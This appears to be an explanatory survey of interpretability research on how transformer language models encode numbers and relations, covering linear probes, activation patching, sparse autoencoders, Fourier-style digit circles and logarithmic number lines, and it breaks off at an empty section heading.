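# How transformer models represent numbers and structured data

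## What it means for a model to represent a number or a relation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Between the input and the prediction, it works only with vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. Any information the model uses about a date, a price or the subject of a sentence must therefore be encoded in vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, try to find out how. For several years, most of them assumed that each property has its own direction and that the distance along it gives the property's strength. Experiments since 2024 have revealed more complex encodings, in which a number is represented by points on several circles at once or a relation by two vectors multiplied together.

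### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models split numbers in different ways. Llama 3 keeps any string of up to three digits whole, so 17 is one token, while 2024 becomes "202" and "4". Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 split every number into single digits, so their layers have to combine a 1 and a 7 to represent 17. GPT-2's vocabulary was built by merging frequent strings, so common numbers have their own tokens and rarer ones are split irregularly. An experimenter looking for "the vector for 17" can therefore use a single token position in Llama 3, but not in Gemma 2, where the number spans two tokens.

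Each token starts as a vector from a look-up table, with 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. The layers then update it. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does two things:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

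Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every position by linear maps. The head weights each earlier position by how well its key matches the current position's query, then adds the weighted average of those positions' values. In "17 + 5 =", a head can bring information about both numbers to the equals sign. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative values with zero. After the last layer, one more linear map turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

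Both attention and the MLP begin with a linear map, so if a linear map can pick a property out of the residual stream, the next component can use that property in a single step. This is the main practical reason interpretability researchers care whether a code is linear.

### Features as directions

An activation is the value of an internal vector, here usually the residual stream, on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations: "this text is French", or "this number is odd". The linear representation hypothesis, in its strong form, holds that an activation is a sum of features and that each feature is one direction scaled by a strength:

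h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ is a fixed vector for the first feature, and a₁ depends on the input. A model that writes about many subjects needs far more features than it has coordinates, but a space with 4,096 coordinates has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model gives features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes some interference, which is tolerable because few features are active at once.

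How many features a model can store in a given number of dimensions depends on how it reads them back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features linearly, as in the sum above, from reading them linearly, by taking a dot product of h with a fixed vector. Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active on any input. With an arbitrary reading method, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. With linear reading, they proved that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that the number cannot be much smaller. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with an arbitrary method and quadruples them with linear reading. In both cases the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports superposition as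 a theory. The gap also means that a linear map may not be able to read features that a model stores linearly.

Their proof also shows that storing and reading use different vectors. Suppose two features lie in a plane, with "cat" stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). Although these directions are far from perpendicular, the reading vector (1, −1) gives exactly 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and (0, 1) gives 0 for cat and 1 for happy. A reading vector only has to be perpendicular to the *other* features' storage directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, criticize much existing work on the same grounds, arguing that a vector that reads a property and a vector that changes it are different mathematical objects, even when both are lists of 4,096 numbers.

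### Reading a feature, and testing whether the model uses it

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a feature. An experimenter runs the model on inputs whose property is known, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the property on new inputs. A probe can fail even when the model has a linear code, if the experimenter describes the property differently from how the model encodes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello. Probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code, but probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%, showing that the model did encode the board linearly.

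Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether later layers use it. Testing that requires intervening in the model's computation.

Activation patching is the basic intervention. A researcher runs the model on a base prompt, "17 + 5 =", and on a source prompt, "23 + 5 =". The researcher then copies the activation at the first number's position, at some layer, from the source run into the base run and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from 22 to 28, that activation carries the first number in a form that the rest of the model uses.

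Patching a whole vector moves everything in it, however, including whatever else the model keeps at that position. To narrow things down, researchers look for a causal subspace, a small set of directions in which swapping coordinates is enough to swap the answer. The interchange formula is

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − Π) R h_base + Π R h_source]

R rotates the activation into new coordinates. Π keeps a chosen few of those coordinates and sets the others to zero, while I − Π does the opposite. The bracket therefore takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. In distributed alignment search, the usual method, the experimenter fixes the number of chosen coordinates in advance, freezes the model, and trains R until the swaps produce the right counterfactual answers. Because R is trained to produce the effect under study, the relevant measure is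 the success rate on pairs not used in training.

The formula swaps an entire subspace at once, so it can show that a plane carries a number's last digit without showing how the ten digits are arranged in that plane.

### The number 17 on a line and on circles

The most obvious code for a number is a point on a line: one direction, with 17 at distance 17. The alternative that recurs in language models is a Fourier feature, a pair of coordinates that places the number n on a circle of period T:

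(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

With period T, adding one to the number rotates the point by 360/T degrees, so it returns to its start after T steps. With period 10, the number 17 is at 17 × 36 = 612 degrees, which is the same angle as 252 degrees, and its coordinates are about −0.31 and −0.95. The table shows this calculation for four periods, with numbers from 0 to 99.

| Code | Coordinates of 17 | Numbers at the same point | Easy to read linearly |
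|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 17 | 17 only | Size, such as "more than 12" |
| Circle, period 2 | (−1, 0) | All odd numbers | Odd or even |
| Circle, period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on | Remainder after division by 5 |
| Circle, period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 17, 27 and so on | Last digit |
| Circle, period 100 | (0.48, 0.88) | 17 only | Rough position between 0 and 99 |

A property is "easy to read" here if a cut-off on a single dot product detects it reliably. On the circle of period 10, the dot product with (−0.31, −0.95) is 1 for every number that ends in 7, 0.81 for those ending in 6 or 8, and less for all others, so a cut-off at 0.9 detects a final 7. No cut-off on the line can do this, because 7, 17 and 27 lie scattered among numbers with other endings. The circle of period 100 holds enough information to identify 17, but the dot product that gives 1 for 17 gives 0.998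 for 18, so a little noise would confuse the two.

Circles with short periods can also be combined. Those with periods 2 and 5 together determine a number's last digit. For example, 7 is the only digit that is both odd and two more than a multiple of 5. Adding the two circles' dot products gives 2 for a final 7 and at most 1.31 for any other digit, a wider margin than the circle of period 10 gives alone.

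A helix combines the line with one or more circles. With a single circle, the numbers lie along a corkscrew. With all four periods in the table, the code for 17 is the list (17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88), which the model can place along any nine directions of its residual stream. The first entry comes from the line and gives the number's size, while the other eight come from the circles and give its digits.

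Placing numbers on a circle also makes some arithmetic simple. On the circle of period 10, adding 5 moves any number half a turn, so 17 at (−0.31, −0.95) goes to 22 at (0.31, 0.95). A rotation by a fixed angle is a linear map. Adding two numbers that both vary is harder because it requires products of their coordinates, as in cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and a linear map cannot multiply one input by another.

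### Who defends which form of the hypothesis

A circle needs two coordinates, so the strong form cannot accommodate it as a single feature. The weaker form keeps the sum and lets each part have a few dimensions:

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

For the last digit, f₁ could be the pair (cos, sin) and V₁ a matrix whose two columns span the corresponding plane in the residual stream. If every f has only one coordinate, this version reduces to the strong form. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* after finding weekdays and months arranged on circles.

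Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, whose group had popularised the original hypothesis in 2022, accepted the correction. He wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the earlier definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and he defended only the second. By "behave linearly" he meant that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. He argued that most interpretability work can adapt if features turn out to have several dimensions, but that if addition fails, "it's back to the drawing board". Numbers do not quite fit the scaling condition, because on a line that starts at zero, doubling the vector for 17 gives 34 rather than a more intense 17.

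Few people now argue outright for the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, and it survives mainly as an assumption behind methods. Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separated it from the weaker claim that some features are directions. Smith later wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title, and that the strong view had become much less common. Barez and colleagues call linearity a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The weaker claim is safe, but Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute it, and they want each claim tied to a named model, layer, feature and dataset. They also found that a large share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis use it to justify a method without testing it.

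Single directions may still describe much of how models represent things. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write activations as a sum of single directions and curved parts. They separate the two by using the fact that moving along a straight ray from the origin changes an activation parallel to itself, while moving around a circle changes it at right angles. They trained a small network with a 16-dimensional residual stream to add numbers modulo 53 and to copy eight unrelated quantities. The network used two circles in four dimensions for the addition and eight more dimensions for the copied quantities. Keeping only the straight part of the activations preserved the copying but reduced the addition to chance, and keeping only the rest preserved the addition but ruined the copying. In three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the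 straight part held most of the content that they could translate into words, with exceptions on tasks whose geometry they knew to be curved. This suggests that single directions are the common case, but the translation into words used a linear map, which may well have biased the result towards them.

### Four different things called nonlinear

Much of the argument over linearity arises because people use "non-linear" for several situations. In the mildest, a feature spans several dimensions of a flat subspace. Engels and colleagues give a test for whether such a feature is just a combination of ordinary features. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might count as independent, and dog breeds are mutually exclusive. A number's last digit, represented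 on a circle, meets neither condition. If the cosine is −0.31, the sine can take only two values, and rotating the plane does not remove this dependence. Such a feature is "non-linear" only in the sense that it does not lie on a single line, and a linear probe can still read both of its coordinates.

The points for the ten digits lie on a ring in their plane, and points inside the ring have no meaning. For example, the point halfway between 2 and 7 is the centre of the circle, which represents no digit. The general term for a set of points like this ring is a manifold. Its shape affects steering, which means changing an activation on purpose to change the output, because moving in a straight line from one value to another can leave the region that the model normally uses. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for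 age, temperature, weekday and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations step by step between the average points for neighbouring values, the output probabilities changed smoothly. They use a sum of manifolds as their working model but do not claim that networks in general obey it.

Relations bring in products. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a plain sum with one vector per concept. A plain sum of "dog", "bites" and "man" is the same whoever does the biting, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) accordingly treats structured data as an open problem for the hypothesis. One remedy is role-filler binding by multiplication. Give each role a vector, multiply every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of its role, and add up the resulting grids of numbers:

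M = dog · subjectᵀ + man · objectᵀ

If the role vectors have length one and are perpendicular, then M · subject = dog, and M · object = man. Reading the filler for a fixed role is therefore a linear operation. The code is nonlinear only in that the role and the filler can vary together, as the two angles can in the cosine of a sum.

The remaining case is a code that no linear map can decode. The clearest example comes from recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The two smallest networks, with vectors of 48 and 64 coordinates, reproduced 95% and 97% of the sequences exactly. But when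 they searched these networks for a subspace for each position and swapped its contents, the swaps almost never worked. In the networks with 512 and 1,024 coordinates, the same swaps worked 91% and 100% of the time.

The small networks store position by magnitude. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and each later position gets a smaller scale, roughly like

h = 1 · v_first + 0.1 · v_second + 0.01 · v_third

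The network stores a sequence as a sum of token vectors, each scaled according to its position. The largest term determines the first output. The network then feeds that token back in and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the next term as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each layer has to be removed before the next can be read. Linear probes and small nonlinear networks both failed to decode the whole sequence at once. An intervention that subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, at the scale for that position, changed the chosen token correctly 83% and 87% of the time in the two small networks.

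This refutes the claim that neural networks in general use only linear codes, but the evidence comes from recurrent networks, not transformers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar when space is limited, but they did not test this, and the trick relies on reading a sequence back in order.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and causal subspaces require an experimenter to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, often several times larger than the number of coordinates in h. An encoder computes strengths z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the columns of a matrix D hold the directions. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

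‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D have length one because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D. Each unit, with its strength and direction, is called a latent. Because each latent has exactly one direction, the strong form of the hypothesis is built into the design, and the dictionary can represent a circle only as a group of latents.

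## How a single number is laid out, and why periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear

Researchers have reported three layouts for the value of a single number: a straight line, a line on which large numbers crowd together, and a separate circle for each decimal digit. All three reports include Mistral 7B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from using probes designed to detect different things. The layouts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest.

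### A line for size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition questions, with 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. They fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at the last digit of each number x. The probe predicted log₂ x because regression on x itself, which spanned nine orders of magnitude, gave erratic results. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but when they were converted back into ordinary numbers, fewer than half were within 1% of the right value at any layer. A small neural network with 256 hidden units did no better than the linear probe, which Zhu and colleagues took as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so.

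The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in log₂ x for numbers drawn in this way. A probe that only counted digits would score almost perfectly. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions form horizontal bands, one for each digit count. By layer 10 they lie close to the true values, and by layer 30 they are noisy again. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with the same number of digits as the real one. Those probes did worse, so the activations contain information about the number beyond its length.

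To test whether Mistral 7B uses this line, the probe's direction was added to its residual stream while it answered four-digit sums. Doing so in layers 14 to 19 raised the answer in 73% of cases. Any increase counted as a success, and in one example the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. The direction affects the size of the answer, but the test gives little evidence of how precisely.

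Their patching experiment suggests that the model represents numbers digit by digit. They ran Mistral 7B on 5678 + 1234 and replaced activations at layer 8 with those from a run on 9999 + 1234. Replacing the activation at the 5 changed the answer from 6912 to 10912, as if only that digit had become a 9. Replacing the activation at the 8 changed the answer to 6913. A linear probe can read an approximate value for the whole number at that last position, but the patch there changed only the final digit.

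*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a later set of probes for log₂ x in Mistral 7B. On a mixture of decimal and scientific notation, they explained over 99.8% of the variance, with a median relative error of 2.3%. The paper attributes this precision to the probes overfitting to very specific prompt formats. On numbers in the text of scientific papers, the share of variance explained fell to 51%. One suggested reason is that numbers with different roles in a text occupy different subspaces, which a single linear probe could not cover.

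### A compressed line

A probe trained on log₂ x cannot show that the model represents numbers logarithmically. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the numbers' values and finds the direction along which activations vary most. Each prompt gave three examples of a number copied across an equals sign, then "x=" with the number under study as x, and they recorded the activation at the final equals sign. They tested the numbers from 1 to 20, then clusters of 40 numbers around 100, around 1,000 and so on.

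They averaged the position of each cluster along the main direction and fitted the gap between one cluster and the next as

gapᵢ ≈ α · βⁱ

If the numbers lie on a linear scale, each gap is ten times the one before and β is 10. If they lie on a logarithmic scale, the gaps are equal and β is 1. A β below 1 means stronger compression than a logarithmic scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues compared PCA with partial least squares, a supervised method that fits a direction to the numbers' actual values. In the table, an order score of 1 means PCA's direction puts the numbers in perfect order.

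| Model | Order score, PCA | β, PCA | β, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing of numbers in every model is far closer to logarithmic than to linear, although the value for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers are barely in order. The main direction accounts for 31% to 60% of the variance, so much of what distinguishes one number from another lies in other directions. Length is a possible confound here too. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random strings of letters of matching lengths, the order scores were still 0.89 in Pythia and Mistral, and between 0.11 and 0.57 in the other four models.

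The supervised method gives higher values of β for the same models, and in Mistral the fitted spacing is close to even, though with a large uncertainty of ±8.28. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that supervision distorts the true spacing. But the activations may contain both spacings. In a space of thousands of dimensions, one direction can follow log n while another follows n, just as each coordinate of a helix follows a different function of n. PCA finds the direction with the most variance, and a supervised probe finds the direction that best matches its target. Whether the number line is linear or logarithmic would then depend on which direction is measured.

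### Do the two lines agree?

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that both groups are right. A logarithmic curve is smooth, so any short stretch of it is almost straight, and a linear probe can work well there. AlQuabeh and colleagues had suggested something similar about studies that use a narrow range of numbers.

A logarithm is close to a straight line over a short range. It departs from one by at most 1.3% of its total rise between 900 and 1,000, but by up to 58% between 1 and 1,000. The numbers in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues ran from 10 to nearly ten billion, which is too wide a range for this approximation to hold. Their results also don't need this explanation. Cacioli describes their probes as working best with linear targets, but Zhu and colleagues predicted log₂ x in all their experiments and used "linear" to describe how the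 probe reads the activations. The two findings agree, because both describe a line on which equal ratios take up equal distances.

Cacioli's measurements support a logarithmic number line. He took 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, placed them in five short sentences, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averaged activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. At all 16 layers in the second half of each model, differences in log n predicted these distances better than differences in n. In Llama's best layers, the rank correlation with distance was 0.93 to 0.96 for differences in log n and 0.51 to 0.69 for differences in n.

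However, these measurements provide almost no information about digits. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero and the other is 15. On a circle of period 10, those 16 numbers would occupy a single point. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted very badly. They never did, so he did not check. He also reports that log n explains 55% to 63% of the variance in distances and digit structure only 8% to 15%, but he measured digit structure by the number of digits, not which digits they were.

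The causal evidence for the logarithmic line is also weak. At layer 5, moving activations along a direction for log n changed Llama's choice between two quantities about four times as much as moving them along random directions, but the shift was still less than three percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. Cacioli obtained the direction by fitting 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, so many other directions would fit equally well. The test would also have missed any nonlinear use of the line in later layers.

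### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) had Llama 3 8B solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model added numbers as noisy positions on a line, its wrong answers should have clustered just above and below the right one. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the last. When the model compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, it was right for 94% of pairs differing in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds, although the hundreds pairs were much further apart in value.

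They then trained a probe for each digit, which took the model's activation for a number up to 2,000 and predicted the digit's point on a circle of period 10. They used 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method with numbers written in base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and the other bases from 2 to 14 gave 16% or less. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value, with a different angle for each number, identified about 1% of numbers or fewer. The Llama result is more surprising, because its three-digit tokens do not require the model to separate the digits.

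To test whether the circles affect the model's output, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the activation at layer 3 to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close one in about half. Moving the activation along a line towards the target number worked less than 1% of the time. The model thus makes some use of the circles, but the many failures mean it may also use other codes, as Levy and Geva accept. They add that information may have left the number's position before layer 3.

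They propose that models use such a code because it resists noise. If numbers are placed along a line, a 1% error can turn 120 into 121, but if each digit is one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle, a small error still leaves it closest to the correct point.

The digit circles closely resemble Fourier features. The circle for the units digit is exactly the Fourier feature of period 10. For the tens digit, the probe's target puts all the numbers from 10 to 19 at one point, 36 degrees, whereas a Fourier feature of period 100 gives each of them a different angle. A probe could hardly distinguish the two, because after the smooth circle is rotated by 16.2 degrees, the numbers 10 to 19 lie between 19.8 and 52.2 degrees, and each is closer to 36 degrees than to any other digit's point. The intervention can't distinguish them either, since half a turn on a circle of period 100 would also change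 375 to 325. The experiments therefore support circles with decimal periods, but they don't show that the model handles tens and hundreds in discrete steps.

### Reading exact values with sine waves

If models encode numbers as waves, a probe built from waves should recover their exact values. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues tested this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), using input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its input tokens. They used models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all with one token for each integer from 0 to 999.

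Each model has only one input vector for 17, so an ordinary classifier tested on 17 would have had no example of that class. Their probe avoids this by computing a description of every number from a formula. For an embedding x, it gives each candidate n the score

score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

Here s(n) is a list of sines and cosines of n at fixed frequencies. The learned map W_in compresses the embedding to 100 coordinates, and the learned map W_out converts s(n) to the same 100 coordinates. The probe's prediction is the n with the highest score. Since s(17) is computed from the formula, the probe can predict 17 even if it was trained only on other numbers.

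This probe was nearly perfect in almost every model when tested on numbers left out of training. It consistently beat a linear probe, a probe that assumed a logarithmic line, and a version of itself that used binary digits instead of waves. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, its accuracy dropped to zero, so the probe's design alone does not explain the result. The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings have little wave-like structure, yet it gets only 0.05% of simple additions wrong, so a model evidently does not need a clean sinusoidal code in its embeddings to do arithmetic well.

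The low precision that Zhu and colleagues found was therefore partly due to their probe, although they also had a harder task, with numbers of up to ten digits. Kadlčík and colleagues then found that their own probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999 in Llama 3 1B, and adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern of the rest. Errors in additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors in multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This small experiment links how the model encodes numbers to the answers it gives.

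### How closely model families agree

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the work to later layers and ordinary text. In their version of the probe, each coordinate j has a single wave whose strength, frequency and starting angle the training adjusts:

sⱼ(n) = aⱼ sin(fⱼ n + φⱼ)

They collected numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical problems, and tested six models layer by layer on numbers absent from training. Across models, the wave-based probes were over 80% accurate in nearly all cases and over 90% in most. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. In the layers between, a probe trained on all the other layers read the remaining one with close to 100% accuracy, so the code changes little from layer to layer. Most earlier work used arithmetic prompts. Probes trained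 on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text.

Longer numbers occupy several tokens, and the activation at the last token also contains information about the earlier ones. In the Llama model, a probe on that activation recovered the group of digits just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth group back.

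To compare model families, Štefánik and colleagues checked whether numbers that are close together in one model's embeddings are also close in another's. For every pair of models, the agreement was stronger for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens, though some Phi models matched the rest less well. They also ranked each model's Fourier frequencies by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in every model. This slightly overstates the agreement, because they chose 63 as the largest cut-off at which it was perfect, but the random tokens showed no such agreement. They say they left out models above 30 billion parameters, so their evidence for the "universal" code in their title does not cover OLMo 2 32B.

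### A peak is not a readable remainder

Agreement on frequencies has a less interesting possible cause, which Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, investigated. They measured how strongly the embeddings e(n) of the numbers 0 to N − 1 repeat with each period. For a frequency ν, which is 1 divided by the period, the calculation is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

If the embeddings repeat every ten numbers, the terms for ν = 1/10 reinforce one another and the squared length of F_ν peaks there. Otherwise the terms mostly cancel.

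Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system Fu and colleagues examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the newer recurrent model Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign each word one fixed vector based on its use in text. The peaks appeared even when the team replaced the embedding with a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, although such counts do not encode last digits in any useful way. A likely reason is that people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 51 and 203, so the counts rise and fall with period 10.

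Their theorem explains the gap. Sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T, written n mod T. Let μ_r be the average embedding of the class with remainder r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Let Φ_T be the total strength at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. Then

Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖²

A peak thus measures how far apart the class averages are. It gives no information about how widely the members of each class scatter around their average. The theorem has two parts:

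- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance.
- For any Φ_T, however large, some embeddings have at least that much strength at period T while no linear probe does noticeably better than chance.

The statement about a zero peak holds only for probes that rely on differences between averages. Suppose three even numbers have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, yet a cut at zero classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used for their probes, would still perform at chance on these numbers, because with equal averages its training loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

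For the other part they construct an embedding with a single coordinate. Write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

For 17 with T = 10, r is 7 and m is 1. The average of class r is Ar plus a constant that is the same for every class, so B has no effect on the distances between averages. The strength at period T depends only on A:

Φ_T = N · A²(T² − 1)/12

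The worked example has 1,000 numbers, T = 10 and A = 5. With B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so nine cuts separate the ten classes perfectly. With B = 31, the number 7 is still at 35, but 17 is at 66 and 997 is at 3,104. Every class now has a point every 31 units along the whole line, so any long stretch contains about as many points from each class. A linear probe can only divide the line into ten stretches and assign one class to each, so its accuracy is about 11% at best. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases.

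### The same data in different networks

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored linear probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification whatever the number of classes. Each embedding had 1,024 coordinates and there were only 1,000 numbers, so a probe could fit almost any labelling of its training numbers. They therefore scored the probes only on held-out numbers.

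The transformer scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network with a linear update rule, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance for every T, even though its total strength at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. The members of each class were so spread out in the LSTM that the best direction separated the classes about a hundred times less well. Adding residual connections like a transformer's raised the LSTM's scores to 85 and 39.

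The transformer scored only 64 for T = 5, even though the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. The digits 2 and 7 leave the same remainder but are at opposite points on a circle of period 10, so no linear probe can group them together while excluding the digits between them. The probe needs a separate code of period 5, which was probably weaker in this small model.

Published models do better. The table gives kappa for embeddings of single-token numbers, and values near or below zero mean chance.

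| Model | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 9 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99 | −4 | 99 | −9 | −7 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 34 | 100 | −7 | −3 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | −10 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100 | 99 | 100 | 84 | 92 | 100 |

Probes can read a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 even in GPT-2, but they can read remainders unrelated to decimal notation only in some larger or newer models. Matching peaks across model families, such as the 63 frequencies above, could in principle reflect only shared number counts, so the successful probes are better evidence that the models have learned similar codes.

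### Which parts of the training text matter

Fu and colleagues then retrained the transformer with particular kinds of information removed. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, but the last digit did not always stay readable.

| Training condition | Kappa for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77 |
| At most 2 numbers visible to one another | 53 |
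| No number can see another | 45 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The random draws preserve only how often each number occurs, which confirms that frequency alone produces the peaks. The readable code comes from context. Replacing numbers with ones from other documents keeps the number sequences realistic but breaks their connection with the surrounding words, and this damages the code more than preventing numbers from interacting with one another. The surrounding words therefore seem to carry much of the information, with nearby numbers adding to it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains mathematically how regular patterns of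 co-occurrence can produce Fourier-shaped codes, which is also relevant to the rings of calendar dates.

The training algorithm had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85 for T = 10 with Muon, a recent method for updating weights, and 72 with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet also scored higher with Muon (78 versus 70), but the recurrent network Mamba-2 scored slightly higher with AdamW (80 versus 77).

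To test whether readable remainders are useful, Fu and colleagues trained two of the transformers further on addition. The one first trained on the original text learned six-digit and nine-digit sums faster than the one first trained on random draws. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the code for remainders, because training on random draws would also have damaged everything else the model could learn about numbers.

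### Periods from arithmetic and the tokenizer

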